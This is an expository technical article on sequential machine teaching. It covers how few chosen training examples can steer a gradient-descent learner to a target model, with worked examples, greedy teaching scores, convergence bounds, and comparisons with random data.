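# Sequential machine teaching: how few training examples can steer a gradient-based learner to a chosen model

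## What does the teacher control, and what counts as teaching time?

Sequential machine teaching studies how to choose training examples, one after another, so that a learning algorithm arrives at a model chosen in advance. Machine learning usually looks for an unknown model using data from the world, but here the model is already known and the task is to find data that will produce it. The *learner* is an algorithm that changes its model by a fixed rule after each example, the *teacher* chooses the examples, and the *target model* is the one the teacher wants the learner to reach. Most of the theory concerns the smallest number of examples needed to reach the target model.

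A teacher who knows the target model may still have no way to install it directly in the learner. In *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) give the example of a geologist who can tell igneous from sedimentary rock but can teach students to do so only by showing them rocks. They also compare how many examples it takes to locate a cut-off between 0 and 1, where every point below the cut-off is negative and every point above it is positive. To place the cut-off to within 0.001, a learner that sees random points needs on the order of 1,000 of them. A learner that chooses which points to have labelled, halving the interval each time, needs about 10. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples at any level of precision, one just below the cut-off and one just above.

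### One step of the learner

The standard worked case is a linear model that learns by gradient descent. The model is a list of weights, w. An example consists of a list of features, x, and a label, y, which is a single number. The model's prediction is w·x, the sum of each weight times its feature. Squared loss, ½(w·x − y)², measures how far the prediction is from the label, and its gradient with respect to the weights is (w·x − y)x. After each example the learner takes one step against that gradient, with a step size η:

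w(t+1) = w(t) − η(w(t)·x − y)x

Suppose the current model is (0, 1), the target is (1, 0), the step size is 0.01, and the teacher shows x = (0.6, −0.8) with the label 1. The prediction is −0.8, so the error is −1.8. The learner adds 0.01 × 1.8 × (0.6, −0.8) to its weights, which become (0.0108, 0.9856). This reduces the distance to the target from 1.414 to 1.396.

The model always moves along the line of x, by a distance of η times the size of the error times the length of x. The label therefore affects only how far the model moves along that line and whether it moves forwards or backwards.

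Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018) warn in *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching* that this problem is harder to solve by hand than it looks. The model is linear, but the update is nonlinear in x because x appears both in the prediction and as the direction of the step. With a label of zero, doubling x makes the step four times as long. The same example also moves different models by different amounts, so its value depends on the learner's current model.

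### The minimum-time problem

Lessard and colleagues give the teacher full knowledge: the starting model w0, the target w*, the update rule with its step size, and the *input set*, meaning all the examples the teacher may use. In their case the input set contains every example whose feature vector has length at most R_x and whose label lies between −R_y and R_y. The problem is then to find

the smallest T for which examples (x(0), y(0)), …, (x(T−1), y(T−1)) from the input set take the learner from w(0) = w0 to w(T) = w*.

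That smallest T is the *teaching time*. It is the number of examples shown, so an example shown five times counts five times. The computation the teacher does to find the sequence is not counted. Some work uses a looser definition, in which the learner only has to come within a distance ε of the target. The difference can matter a good deal, as an example below shows.

Teaching time T also depends heavily on the step size η. To move the learner from (0, 1) to (1, 0), with features and labels both limited to size 1, Lessard and colleagues found sequences of 3 examples at η = 0.4, 75 at η = 0.02 and 1,499 at η = 0.001. The product ηT is 1.2 in the first case and about 1.5 in the other two, so for small steps T is roughly 1.5/η on this task. Comparing teaching times between learners with different step sizes therefore means little unless each time is first multiplied by the learner's η.

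Problems like this one have a large literature in control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time. Control engineers call the system the plant, the numbers that describe its present condition the state, and whatever the controller may choose the input. *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018) treats the learner as the plant, its current model w(t) as the state, and the next training example as the input. The objective assigns a penalty of 1 to every step, which favors short sequences, and an infinite penalty to finishing anywhere other than w*, which requires the learner to reach it.

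The teacher's answer can take two forms. An *open-loop sequence* is a list of examples that the teacher fixes before training begins. A *feedback policy* is a rule that takes the learner's current model and returns the next example. Under full knowledge, a policy is no faster than a sequence, because the starting state and the inputs of a deterministic system together determine every later state (Bertsekas, 2019, *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*). The teacher can compute the learner's model after the hundredth example before showing the first, so observing the learner during training provides no new information.

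Looking starts to pay once the prediction can go wrong, and on a real computer it does go slightly wrong. Lessard and colleagues point out that small numerical errors accumulate over a long sequence, so a learner that receives a precomputed list will drift away from the expected path. A policy would correct the drift. In principle the teacher can find the best policy by working backwards from the target. Write N(w) for the fewest steps from a model w to w*. Then N(w*) is 0, and for any other model

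N(w) = 1 + the smallest value of N(w′) among all models w′ that one example can produce from w.

The best next example is any that attains the minimum. This method is dynamic programming, and it rests on what Bertsekas calls the principle of optimality: the tail of an optimal sequence is itself optimal from the point where it starts. But the teacher needs N for every model the learner might hold, not just those along one path. There are infinitely many such models, in a space with as many dimensions as the model has weights. Lessard and colleagues consider the continuous-time version of this equation generally too hard to solve, and they compute open-loop sequences instead.

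### Why a sequence is a different problem from a set

Earlier work in this field studied sets of examples rather than sequences. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, considered a class of yes-or-no rules and asked how many labelled examples a teacher must reveal before only one rule in the class still fits. The *teaching dimension* of the class is the smallest number that suffices for the hardest rule to teach. They required the examples to work for every learner that sticks to rules consistent with what it has seen, and deliberately did not assume that the teacher knew the learner's algorithm. If teacher and learner could agree on a method beforehand, they might also agree on a code in which the first example names the target, which would make the measure trivial.

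Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, illustrate the definition with the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and the eleven possible cut-offs on them. To teach that the positive numbers begin at 9, the teacher shows 8 as negative and 9 as positive, which rules out every other cut-off. The two extreme cut-offs, where all the numbers are positive or all are negative, need only one example each. These counts depend only on the target and the other possible cut-offs, not on where the learner started or how it updates.

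Under this definition, the teaching dimension is infinite when the numbers are continuous, because infinitely many cut-offs lie between any negative point and any positive point, and no finite set of examples isolates one. Yet two examples at equal distances either side of the cut-off are enough for a support vector machine, a standard classifier that puts its boundary as far as it can from the nearest examples of each kind. Two are enough because this learner has a rule for picking one candidate out of many, and the teacher can exploit that rule. Liu and Zhu therefore write the teaching dimension as a function of both the target model and the learning algorithm.

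Their results show how much the second one matters. They take three linear learners, each with a penalty of weight λ on large weights, and find the smallest training set that yields exactly w*. Ridge regression, which is least squares with that penalty, needs one example for any nonzero target. A support vector machine needs λ‖w*‖² examples, rounded up, and logistic regression needs about 3.6 times as many. If λ‖w*‖² is 10, the three counts are 1, 10 and 36 for the same target and penalty.

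The single ridge example also shows why it helps the teacher to know the learning algorithm. For the target (1, 0) and λ = 0.01, one version of Liu and Zhu's construction is x = (0.5, 0) with the label 0.52. The *honest label*, the one the target model would give, is 0.5. But the penalty pulls the learner's weights towards zero, so the teacher has to overstate the label by just enough to cancel the pull. Zhu and colleagues use a one-dimensional version of this example to argue that the learning algorithm is a kind of decoder, because the same data produce one model under plain least squares and another under ridge regression.

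These learners still take the whole training set at once and solve their optimisation problem fully. The order of the examples therefore doesn't matter, and in Zhu's terms the teacher faces a one-step control problem. Order does matter for a gradient learner, because each example updates the model produced by the previous ones. Suppose a single weight starts at 0, the step size is 0.5, and two examples both have the feature 1. If the example labelled 1 comes before the example labelled 0, the weight moves to 0.5 and then to 0.25. In the opposite order, it stays at 0 and then moves to 0.5.

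*Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) calls the number of examples a sequential teacher needs the iterative teaching dimension, and describes this as a shift from the complexity of a model to the complexity of an algorithm. Logistic regression trained by gradient descent can have a different iterative teaching dimension from logistic regression trained by conjugate gradients (a method that reuses earlier search directions), even though the family of models is the same. The starting point and step size also count as part of the algorithm.

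The number of examples a batch learner needs does not predict the number a gradient learner needs, or vice versa. The single ridge example above respects the limits R_x = R_y = 1 and is enough to teach (1, 0), whereas the best known sequence for the gradient learner under those limits, starting from (0, 1) with η = 0.01, has 151 examples. But a batch least-squares learner with no penalty needs at least as many examples as it has weights, because with fewer, other models fit equally well. Liu and Zhu prove a more general lower bound that includes this case. This minimum does not apply to a gradient learner, because it always holds a single model and the teacher only has to move that model to the target.

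### The input set decides the answer

How quickly the teacher can move it depends on which examples are allowed. Suppose that features have length at most R_x but labels can be any number at all. For one step to reach the target, the update rule requires

w0 + η(y − w0·x)x = w*.

The model moves along the line of x, so x must lie along the line from w0 to w*. Take the longest feature vector the limit allows in that direction:

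x = R_x(w* − w0)/‖w* − w0‖.

The step then has length η(y − w0·x)R_x, which has to equal the whole distance ‖w* − w0‖. Solving for the label gives

y = w0·x + ‖w* − w0‖/(ηR_x).

This works for any starting point, any target, any positive step size and any number of weights. The teaching time is always 1, or 0 if the learner starts at the target.

With w0 = (0, 1), w* = (1, 0), η = 0.01 and R_x = 1, the gap is (1, −1), of length 1.414, and x is (0.707, −0.707). The learner's prediction on x is −0.707, and the teacher sets the label to −0.707 + 141.42, or about 140.7. The error of 141.42 times the step size of 0.01 moves the model by 1.414 along x, exactly onto the target. The teacher has used an absurdly large label to make up for a small step size.

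If labels must lie between −1 and 1, the error at (0, 1) is at most 2, so no example there moves the model further than 0.02. If every step could be that long and point straight at the target, 71 would be enough. But close to (1, 0), an example in the direction of the original gap moves the model by at most about 0.0035, because the prediction there is already near the largest label the teacher may give. Because of the label limit, the best known sequence takes 151 steps.

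Requiring honest labels can make the exact teaching time infinite. With honest labels and x pointing along the remaining gap, each step multiplies the distance to the target by 1 − η‖x‖². When features can have length at most 1, the best honest example gives a factor of 0.99, so the distance keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Coming within 0.01 of the target takes 493 steps. If features can have length 1/√η, which is 10 here, the factor becomes zero and one honest example is enough. Liu and colleagues allow any real label in regression but use honest ones in their proof for squared loss. They likewise observe that a large enough limit on the features permits teaching in a single example.

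| Examples the teacher may use | Teacher's choice | Steps from (0, 1) to (1, 0) at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Features up to length 1, any label | x = (0.707, −0.707), y = 140.7 | 1 |
| Features up to length 10, honest labels | x = (7.07, −7.07), y = 7.07 | 1 |
| Features up to length 1, honest labels | x along the remaining gap each time | 493 to come within 0.01; never exact |
| Features up to length 1, labels from −1 to 1 | a computed sequence | 151 (best known) |

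The teacher in the last row can use every example available to the teacher in the row above, because the target (1, 0) has length 1 and its honest labels on features of length 1 or less already lie between −1 and 1. The teacher in the last row can also attach false labels within that range, which lets it reach the target exactly after 151 examples instead of approaching it forever. A teaching time therefore means little unless the input set is stated, including what the teacher may do with the labels.

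An attacker who wants to poison a learner with as few examples as possible solves the same minimum-time problem, with a harmful model in place of w*. Zhu treats this as one case of a wider control problem, in which the attacker typically minimizes the effort of preparing the examples, measured for instance by how far each one departs from clean data. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a spam filter keeps adapting to new mail, and the attacker sends it specially designed messages until its threshold lets certain spam through.

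## How does a greedy teacher choose the next example?

A teacher cannot find the shortest sequence by trying them all. With a *pool* (a fixed list) of 2,000 examples, there are 2,000^700 possible sequences of 700 examples, a number with 2,311 digits. Liu and colleagues avoid this search with a *greedy teacher*, which looks only one step ahead. At each step, it works out where each example in the pool would take the learner and shows the one that would leave it closest to the target. Choosing 700 examples this way takes 1.4 million small calculations. They also call this teacher omniscient, because it has full knowledge of the learner and the target. It does not in general find the shortest sequence, and they do not claim that it does.

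### Difficulty and usefulness

"Closest" here refers to the straight-line distance between the learner's weights and the target's. Write g for the gradient of the loss on some example, so that the learner moves from w to w − ηg. Multiplying out the new squared distance gives

‖w(t+1) − w*‖² = ‖w(t) − w*‖² + η²‖g‖² − 2η g·(w(t) − w*).

The first term on the right is the same for every example. The teacher therefore only has to find the example with the lowest score

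η²‖g‖² − 2η g·(w(t) − w*).

A negative score means the example brings the learner closer to the target. The lowest possible score, −‖w(t) − w*‖², means the learner lands on it.

Liu and colleagues call ‖g‖² the *difficulty* of the example and g·(w(t) − w*) its *usefulness*. For features of length 1, difficulty has a simple meaning. Under squared loss, it is the square of the learner's error. In logistic regression, it is the square of the probability that the learner gives to the wrong label. For a support vector machine, it is 1 if the learner gets the example wrong, or right by too small a margin, and 0 otherwise. Unlike difficulty, usefulness depends on the target, because it measures how well the learner's step on this example lines up with the direction of the target.

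The last section's example, x = (0.6, −0.8) with the label 1, has difficulty 3.24 and usefulness 2.52 for a learner at (0, 1) with the target (1, 0). At η = 0.01 the score is 0.0003 − 0.0504, so the difficulty hardly matters. At η = 1.5 it matters a lot, and in effect penalizes overshooting. The same example moves the learner past the target and leaves it 1.32 away. With the label 0, difficulty drops to 0.64 and usefulness to 1.12, and the learner ends up only 0.28 away. Between these two labels, the greedy teacher would choose 1 at any step size below about 1.08 and 0 above it.

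Liu and colleagues infer that a teacher should start with easy examples and move on to hard ones, as in curriculum learning. They reason that gradients tend to be large early on, so difficulty weighs more heavily at the start. This does not hold for squared loss with honest labels. The gradient is then ((w − w*)·x)x, and for features of length 1, difficulty and usefulness are both equal to ((w − w*)·x)². The score is −η(2 − η) times that number, so for any step size η below 2, the greedy teacher shows the example with the largest error at every step.

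In logistic regression the easy-to-hard order can appear, but usefulness alone is enough to produce it. Suppose that the learner's weights are a fraction k of the target's, and let m = y(w*·x) be the margin by which the target model gets an example right. The usefulness of the example is then

(1 − k)m/(1 + e^(km)),

which is largest at m = 1.28/k. When k is 0.1, the teacher looks for examples with a margin of about 12.8, deep inside their class. When k has risen to 0.9, the best margin is 1.4, much closer to the boundary. The teacher moves from easy to hard examples even if η is so small that the difficulty term makes no difference.

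### The procedure

Each round of greedy teaching has the same five steps:

1. Read the learner's current weights.
2. For every example in the input set, compute the gradient at those weights and the score.
3. Show the learner the example with the lowest score.
4. Let the learner take its gradient step.
5. Stop if the learner is close enough to the target or has used up its steps. Otherwise start again.

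If every score is positive, the published procedure still shows an example, namely the least harmful one.

A greedy teacher that chooses from a pool scans every example in it, so the time each round takes grows in proportion to the size of the pool. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2021) consider this too slow for small home devices, and in *Locality Sensitive Teaching* they replace the scan with a method that takes nearly constant time. A teacher that can make up examples solves an optimization problem instead. With limits on both features and labels, this problem is not convex, as Lessard and colleagues note, so a numerical solver may stop at an example that is not the best one.

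If the features are fixed and the label can be any number, there is a formula. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teaching by Label Synthesis*, show that for squared loss the greedy label is

y = (1 − λ)(w·x) + λ(w*·x), with λ = 1/(η‖x‖²).

The first part contains the learner's prediction and the second contains the honest label. With this label, one step removes all the error along x. When η‖x‖² is 1, λ is 1 and the greedy label is the honest one. When η is 0.01 and x has length 1, λ is 100, and the teacher has to multiply the difference between the prediction and the honest label by 100. The label of 140.7 that taught (1, 0) in one step comes from this formula. Their teacher draws x at random from the pool and computes only the label, so it doesn't have to scan the pool. They prove that, under suitable conditions on the loss, the average squared distance still shrinks exponentially.

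### Why the distance shrinks by a constant factor

Take squared loss and honest labels again, and write e = w − w* for the remaining error. Each step changes the error to

e − η(e·x)x.

Let r be the length of x, let c be the cosine of the angle between x and e, and let s = ηr². Multiplying out shows that the step multiplies the squared distance by

1 − c²s(2 − s).

If s is at most 1, this factor shrinks as x gets longer and as x lines up better with the error. So if ηR_x² is at most 1, the best honest example has length R_x and points along the error. Then c² = 1 and the factor is (1 − ηR_x²)². Its square root, 1 − ηR_x², is the last section's factor for the distance itself.

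With η = 0.01 and R_x = 1, going from a distance of 1 to 0.001 takes 688 steps, because 0.99^688 is the first power of 0.99 below 0.001. Each further tenfold reduction takes about 229 more. The number of steps therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the distance the teacher will accept. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, call a problem *exponentially teachable* if the number of examples grows no faster than some power of log(1/ε). If the teacher has to test the learner to find its current model, the test questions count as examples too.

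The general theorem extends this argument to other losses. Let β be the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction w·x, so that the gradient is βx. If the teacher shows a multiple of the error, x = γ(w − w*), the new error is

(1 − ηγβ)(w − w*).

Liu and colleagues require that from every model the teacher can find such an x of length at most R_x, with a permitted label, for which

0 < γβ ≤ 1/η.

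The lower limit means that the learner moves towards the target, and the upper one that it does not go past it. There must also be a single positive number ν that γβ never falls below. Each step then leaves at most 1 − ην of the distance, and the learner comes within ε after at most

log(‖w0 − w*‖/ε) / log(1/(1 − ην))

steps, rounded up. The greedy teacher does at least this well, because an example along the error is one of those it compares. For squared loss ν is R_x², which gives the factor found above. (The proofs in the paper's appendix leave out the one half in the squared loss, which doubles the gradient.)

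### Other losses

Under absolute loss, |w·x − y|, β is 1 or −1 however large the error is, so the learner's steps don't shrink as the error does. The theorem's bound is loose here. From a distance of 1, with η = 0.01 and R_x = 1, it gives the same factor of 0.99 and the same 688 steps, but the learner moves 0.01 at every step and arrives exactly at the target after 100 steps.

With hinge loss, which support vector machines use, the label is 1 or −1. The gradient is zero once the learner gets an example right by a margin of at least 1, so such an example doesn't change the learner. Liu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that ‖w*‖ is at most 1. The teacher shows an x of length at most 1 in the direction of w − w*, with the label −1. The learner's prediction on x is ‖x‖ times the remaining distance, which is positive, plus w*·x, which is at least −1. The prediction is therefore greater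 than −1, so the margin is below 1 and the learner moves.

For logistic loss, the same inequality keeps β above 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. With η = 0.01 and features of length 1, each step covers at least 0.0027, so a learner that starts at a distance of 1 can reach the target within 372 steps. The teacher shortens the last x so that the learner does not overshoot. If the target is longer than 1, the teacher can still use this method by shortening x to length 1/‖w*‖, which makes the steps smaller.

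These constructions use the label −1 whatever label the target model would give, and sometimes a teacher can't avoid false labels. Each training step adds a nonnegative multiple of yx to the weights. If y is the target model's label, it has the same sign as w*·x, so the step can't reduce the weights' component along w*. A logistic learner that starts at 2w* therefore can't reach w* through correctly labeled examples alone.

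### Teachers with a limited stock of examples

The theorem supposes that the teacher can make an example in any direction. Liu and colleagues also consider teachers with less freedom.

| What the teacher does | Examples it may show | What they prove |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesizes | Any x of length up to R_x | Exponential rate, under the condition on γβ |
| Combines | Weighted sums of pool items, up to length R_x | The same rate, if such sums can express w0 − w* |
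| Rescales | A multiple of one pool item, up to length R_x | Exponential rate that depends on the pool |
| Picks | Pool items as they are | No general rate |

The condition for combining is essential because every step adds a multiple of x to the weights, so any part of the error outside the span of the pool (the set of all its weighted sums) never changes. Liu and colleagues compared the four teachers on linear regression with a pool of 30 random points. The combining teacher did exactly as well as the synthesizing one with 2 features, but much worse with 70. Thirty points can span at most 30 of the 70 dimensions, so if the initial error points in a random direction, about three quarters of its length lies outside the span.

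A teacher who can only rescale single items also needs some item that points roughly along the error. The *pool volume* measures how badly this can go. Take any direction in the span of the pool, find the item that lines up with it best, and note the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring the sign because the teacher can multiply an item by −1. The pool volume is the smallest such cosine over all directions. (The printed definition divides by the squared length of w, which would make the number depend on how long w is, but the proof uses the cosine.)

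The factor 1 − c²s(2 − s) gives the effect on the rate. In the worst case c equals the pool volume V, and for small steps the number of examples grows as 1/V². If η = 0.01 and R_x = 1, cutting the distance by a factor of 1,000 takes 688 steps when V is 1, about 2,770 when V is 0.5 and about 69,000 when V is 0.1. A pool of 100 features at right angles to one another has a volume of 0.1, because a direction at equal angles to all of them has a cosine of 0.1 with each. With this pool, the teacher has to correct 100 weights one at a time, at about 688 steps each.

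Picking items from a pool without rescaling them is the most restricted case and the closest to practice. For squared loss with labels produced by the target model w*, the error still shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step, as long as the pool spans the error and every item satisfies η‖x‖² < 2. This guarantee fails for logistic loss near the target. A logistic example has a nonzero gradient even at w*, so each item moves the learner by some minimum amount, and with a fixed step size the learner generally keeps moving around the target at a distance of order η. A teacher who can shrink the features avoids this.

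### When greedy teaching cannot lose to random data

Even if greedy teaching converges exponentially, it may not beat random examples at every step. An early greedy choice could leave the learner at a point where further progress is slow, while a learner trained on random examples avoids that point. Liu and colleagues give a condition they call *teaching monotonicity*, which rules this out.

Let D(w) be the distance to the target after a learner at w takes one step on the best possible next example. Suppose that whenever w1 is at least as close to the target as w2, D(w1) is no greater than D(w2). Then a learner taught greedily is never further from the target than one given random examples, provided both start at the same point and use the same step size.

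The proof is by induction. Both learners start at the same distance from the target. Suppose that after k steps the greedy learner, at w1, is at least as close to the target as the random learner, at w2. The greedy learner's next distance is D(w1). The random learner's is at least D(w2), since D(w2) is the smallest distance that any example can achieve from w2. The condition then gives D(w1) ≤ D(w2), so the greedy learner is still at least as close after k + 1 steps.

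This argument assumes nothing about the other learner except that none of its steps can beat the best possible step. It therefore applies whether that learner's examples are random or chosen by a teacher who plans the whole sequence in advance, provided that this teacher draws on the same input set. So wherever the condition holds, the greedy sequence is also the shortest one. This makes the condition much more demanding than a comparison with random data would suggest.

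With squared loss, honest labels and features of any direction up to length R_x, a learner that starts closer to the target can always get at least as close in one step. The smallest distance it can reach, D(w), is (1 − ηR_x²)‖w − w*‖, or zero if a single step is enough, so it depends only on the starting distance. This fails when the teacher can choose any label up to a fixed size. Suppose the target is (1, 0), η is 0.01, and features and labels can have size at most 1. From (0.9, 0), at a distance of 0.1, the best example brings the learner to a distance of about 0.097. From (1, 0.101), which is slightly further away, the example x = (0, −1) with label 1 brings it to 0.090. For this input set, Lessard and colleagues found sequences shorter than the greedy ones.

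The condition also fails for finite pools in general, because progress then depends on whether some item happens to point along the error. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for most of the paper's experiments, which used pools. It also covers only the distance to w*, not the loss or the accuracy on new data, and it does not give the size of the greedy teacher's lead.

### The 2017 experiments

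Liu and colleagues mostly tested a teacher that picks examples from a pool without rescaling them. They compared it with stochastic gradient descent, which draws examples at random, and with batch gradient descent, which averages the gradient over the whole pool at each step. All methods used the same step size, which keeps the comparison simple but doesn't show how much stochastic gradient descent would have gained from a larger one.

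Their first tests used three linear models: ridge regression, logistic regression and a support vector machine. For the two classifiers, they generated 1,000 points per class in 10 dimensions, from Gaussian distributions centred on (0.5, …, 0.5) and (−0.5, …, −0.5). The step size was 0.0001, and the published curves cover 700 to 2,500 steps. The greedy teacher brought all three learners to the target faster than random or batch training did. It also beat a teacher who could see only the learner's predictions. Its lead is smaller or may disappear when measured in computation instead of examples, because each greedy choice from 2,000 points requires 2,000 gradients, as many as a full step of batch gradient descent.

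Liu and colleagues also tested whether the greedy teacher's advantage came from the examples it chose or from their order. They ran ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the set of all examples the teacher had selected. The greedy teacher was faster than this control on all three models, and they conclude that order matters. But the control used the union of the selected examples, which presumably keeps one copy of each. If the teacher had shown some examples many times and others once, the control lost that weighting as well as the order, and the experiment can't separate the two. The choice of examples matters too, since in a separate test on points spread evenly around a circle, random training was faster on the selected set than on the full set.

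The next test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The learner was a logistic regression with 24 random features per image and a step size of 0.001, trained to tell 0 from 1 or 3 from 5. The greedy teacher was again the fastest, though the plotted accuracies for 3 against 5 stay below 75%. The teacher picked easy-looking digits in the first 40 steps and harder ones by steps 601 to 640 and 1,201 to 1,240. Liu and colleagues relate this shift to the trade-off between difficulty and usefulness. At this step size, though, a unit of difficulty counts for only one two-thousandth as much as a unit of usefulness in the score. The shift therefore probably came from usefulness, in the way worked out above for logistic loss, unless the gradients were very large compared with the remaining error.

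Liu and colleagues also taught a classifier to recognize toys in video from head cameras worn by four one-year-olds. Unlike random sampling, the greedy teacher tended to show the same toy many times in a row, much as the infants had seen it. The researchers see this as some support for the idea that such runs help children learn. A simpler explanation may be that, with a step size of 0.001, one step barely changes the scores, so the best example at one step is likely to be among the best at the next.

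The largest test used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Liu and colleagues first trained convolutional networks with 6, 9 and 12 convolutional layers, which reached accuracies of 83.5%, 86.1% and 87.2%. They then retaught only the final layer of the 6-layer network, keeping the layers below it fixed and using the final layer's original trained weights as the target. The learner was therefore a linear classifier with 32 features and 10 outputs, or 320 weights. Over 2,500 steps, the greedy teacher reduced the training loss fastest. Some of the taught layers scored higher on the test images than the originally trained layer, but any layer taught by the greedy teacher that did so had not yet reached its target.

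## How much faster is chosen data than random data?

Liu and colleagues describe the greedy teacher's advantage over random examples as an "exponential speedup". With their teacher, the number of steps the learner needs grows with log(1/ε). Whether this is exponentially better than random data depends mainly on the labels. A learner trained on random examples needs on the order of 1/ε² steps if the labels are noisy, but only a multiple of log(1/ε), as with the teacher, if they are noise-free.

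### Noisy labels

Needell, Srebro and Ward (2013), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent, Weighted Sampling, and the Randomized Kaczmarz algorithm*, give one bound that covers both cases. A learner starts at distance D from w* and takes gradient steps on examples drawn independently at random. With a suitable constant step size, its root-mean-square distance from w* is at most ε after

2 log(2D²/ε²) · (L/μ + σ²/(μ²ε²))

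steps. The bound requires the loss on every example to be convex, with a gradient that changes no faster than L times the change in w. It also requires the average loss to be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least μ in every direction, and w* has to be its minimum. The noise enters through σ², the average squared length of the gradient at w*. If σ² is zero, only the logarithm depends on ε. Otherwise the second term takes over as ε shrinks, and Needell and colleagues call this kind of term unavoidable. In their paper on black-box teaching, Liu and colleagues also give 1/ε² as the rate for strongly convex functions.

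Label noise keeps a learner trained on random data from settling at the target, because a noisy example moves the learner even when it is already there. Suppose the learner uses squared loss and has d weights and learning rate η, the label noise has variance v, and the features have length 1 and point in every direction equally often. Each random step then multiplies the expected squared distance to the target by 1 − η(2 − η)/d and adds η²v, so the distance stops shrinking once its square is about ηdv/2. With 100 weights, η = 0.01 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the learner stalls about 0.07 from the target.

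With random data, smaller steps bring the learner closer to the target but take longer. Starting from a distance of 1, getting within 0.001 takes about 440 million steps, even with the best constant step size, about 0.000002. One more digit of accuracy multiplies that number by more than 100, while a teacher with honest labels and η = 0.01 needs only 229 more steps. The gap therefore grows exponentially with the number of digits. Gradient descent accounts for only part of it, because a least-squares fit to all the data at once would still need about 100 million examples.

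The teacher in this comparison does two things, however. It chooses the features, and it also supplies labels without noise. The two can be separated by working out all four combinations for the same task:

| | Random features | Features along the error |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels, best constant η | 440 million steps | 44,000 steps |
| Honest labels, η = 0.01 | 69,400 steps | 688 steps |

Choosing the features speeds up learning a great deal even when the labels are noisy. Label noise can only move the learner along x, so if x is always parallel to the line from w0 to w*, the learner never leaves that line, whereas random features spread the noise over 100 dimensions. But the number of steps, 44,000 here, still grows as 1/ε². The growth drops to log(1/ε) only when the labels are noise-free, so the exponential part of the speedup comes from removing the noise.

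The fair baseline for measuring the value of choosing features is random features with honest labels, since anyone who knows the target model can compute those labels.

This applies most directly to squared loss. In the bound, "noise" means that the gradients of individual examples differ at w*. In logistic regression they differ even when every label is correct, so σ² is still positive. With a ridge penalty to make the loss strongly convex, 1/ε² is then the right baseline for random data.

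### Honest labels

The best-known result for random data without noise comes from numerical mathematics. The Kaczmarz method solves a system of linear equations by repeatedly moving the current estimate to the nearest point that satisfies the next equation. For the equation w·x = y, this move is the learner's gradient step with η = 1/‖x‖². The method ran in the first medical scanner, but for a long time nobody had a useful estimate of its speed, because it depends on the order of the equations.

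Strohmer and Vershynin, in *A randomized Kaczmarz algorithm with exponential convergence*, got round this by drawing the equations at random, with probabilities proportional to ‖x‖². They prove that each step then multiplies the expected squared distance to the solution by at most

1 − 1/κ².

κ measures how unevenly the features cover the space. If all features have the same length, 1/κ² is the average squared cosine between the features and the direction they cover least. This average can't exceed 1/d, because the squared cosines between any feature and d perpendicular directions add up to 1. When the features cover every direction equally, κ² equals d and the bound is exact.

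The proof uses the one-step factor from the last section, 1 − c²s(2 − s), where s is η‖x‖² and c is the cosine of the angle between x and the error. The teacher makes c² equal to 1 at every step, whereas with random features c² averages 1/d.

With 100 weights, features of length 1 and η = 0.01, each step multiplies the squared distance to the target by 0.9801 with the teacher's examples and by 0.999801 on average with random data. Cutting the distance by a factor of 1,000 takes 688 steps with the teacher and about 69,400 with random data. The teacher is therefore about 101 times faster, which is roughly the number of weights. This ratio stays the same at any accuracy ε, because both step counts grow in proportion to log(1/ε).

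The random learner needs 69,400 steps largely because the step size is small. With η = 1, the Kaczmarz step, it needs about 1,375, making it 50 times faster without any teacher. The larger step helps the teacher even more, since one honest example along the error is then enough. Comparisons at equal step sizes, like those in Liu and colleagues' 2017 experiments, leave out this gain for the random learner.

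Training on random data can also converge geometrically for problems other than linear equations. *Interpolation* means that a single model fits every example exactly, so σ² is zero. Under this condition, *The Power of Interpolation* (2017) proves an exponential rate for smooth convex losses whose average is strongly convex, with a constant step size and batches of any size. *Aiming towards the minimizers* (Liu, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2023) gives a condition under which training on one random example per iteration needs no more iterations, in the worst case, than training on the full data each time. It also shows that sufficiently wide neural networks with a linear output layer satisfy this condition. A large network that can fit all its training data may therefore be closer to the noise-free baseline than to the noisy one.

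### Uneven inputs and fixed pools

Random data do worse when they cover some directions poorly. Suppose the least-covered direction gets a tenth of its equal share, so that κ² is 1,000 instead of 100. If the error lies in that direction, random data with η = 0.01 may need up to about 694,000 steps. A teacher who can make any example still needs 688, so the gain rises from about 100 to about 1,000. Strohmer and Vershynin show that a better proof could not remove the dependence on κ², because every system has a starting point from which the expected squared distance after k Kaczmarz steps is at least 1 − 2k/κ² times its initial value.

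A fixed pool reduces the gain, because it limits the teacher as well. With the last section's pool of 100 perpendicular features and an error that is equally large in every weight, the teacher needs about 68,800 steps, or 688 for each weight. Random draws from the same pool take about 69,400, so the gain falls from a factor of 101 to less than one percent.

Chosen data is about 100 times faster than random data when only one weight is wrong. The teacher shows the one relevant item 688 times, while random sampling needs about 69,400 steps because 99 draws in 100 do nothing. So a teacher that chooses from a pool gains mainly by leaving out examples the learner no longer needs. With η = 1 and all 100 weights wrong, the teacher shows each item once and finishes in 100 steps, while random sampling takes about 519 draws on average to include every item.

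Needell and colleagues use a more extreme pool to show how slow random sampling can be. Only one of its N + 1 examples contains any information about the first weight. With 1,000 examples, uniform sampling takes 1,000 draws on average to find it. That example's feature vector is also about 32 times as long as the others. If the sampler draws examples in proportion to ‖x‖², and scales down the steps on long vectors to compensate, the rare example comes up about half the time. This sampler uses neither the target nor the learner's current model, so part of a teacher's advantage over uniform sampling is available from the features alone.

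If all the features are equally long, the teacher can't use length to choose between examples. It can instead choose the example on which the learner makes the largest error, which is the greedy choice for squared loss and honest labels. This too requires no knowledge of w*, only the labels and the learner's predictions. Strohmer and Vershynin discuss an older version of the Kaczmarz method, called maximal correction, that uses nearly this rule. It converged very well in practice, but users found that it took too much computation because it has to check every equation before each step.

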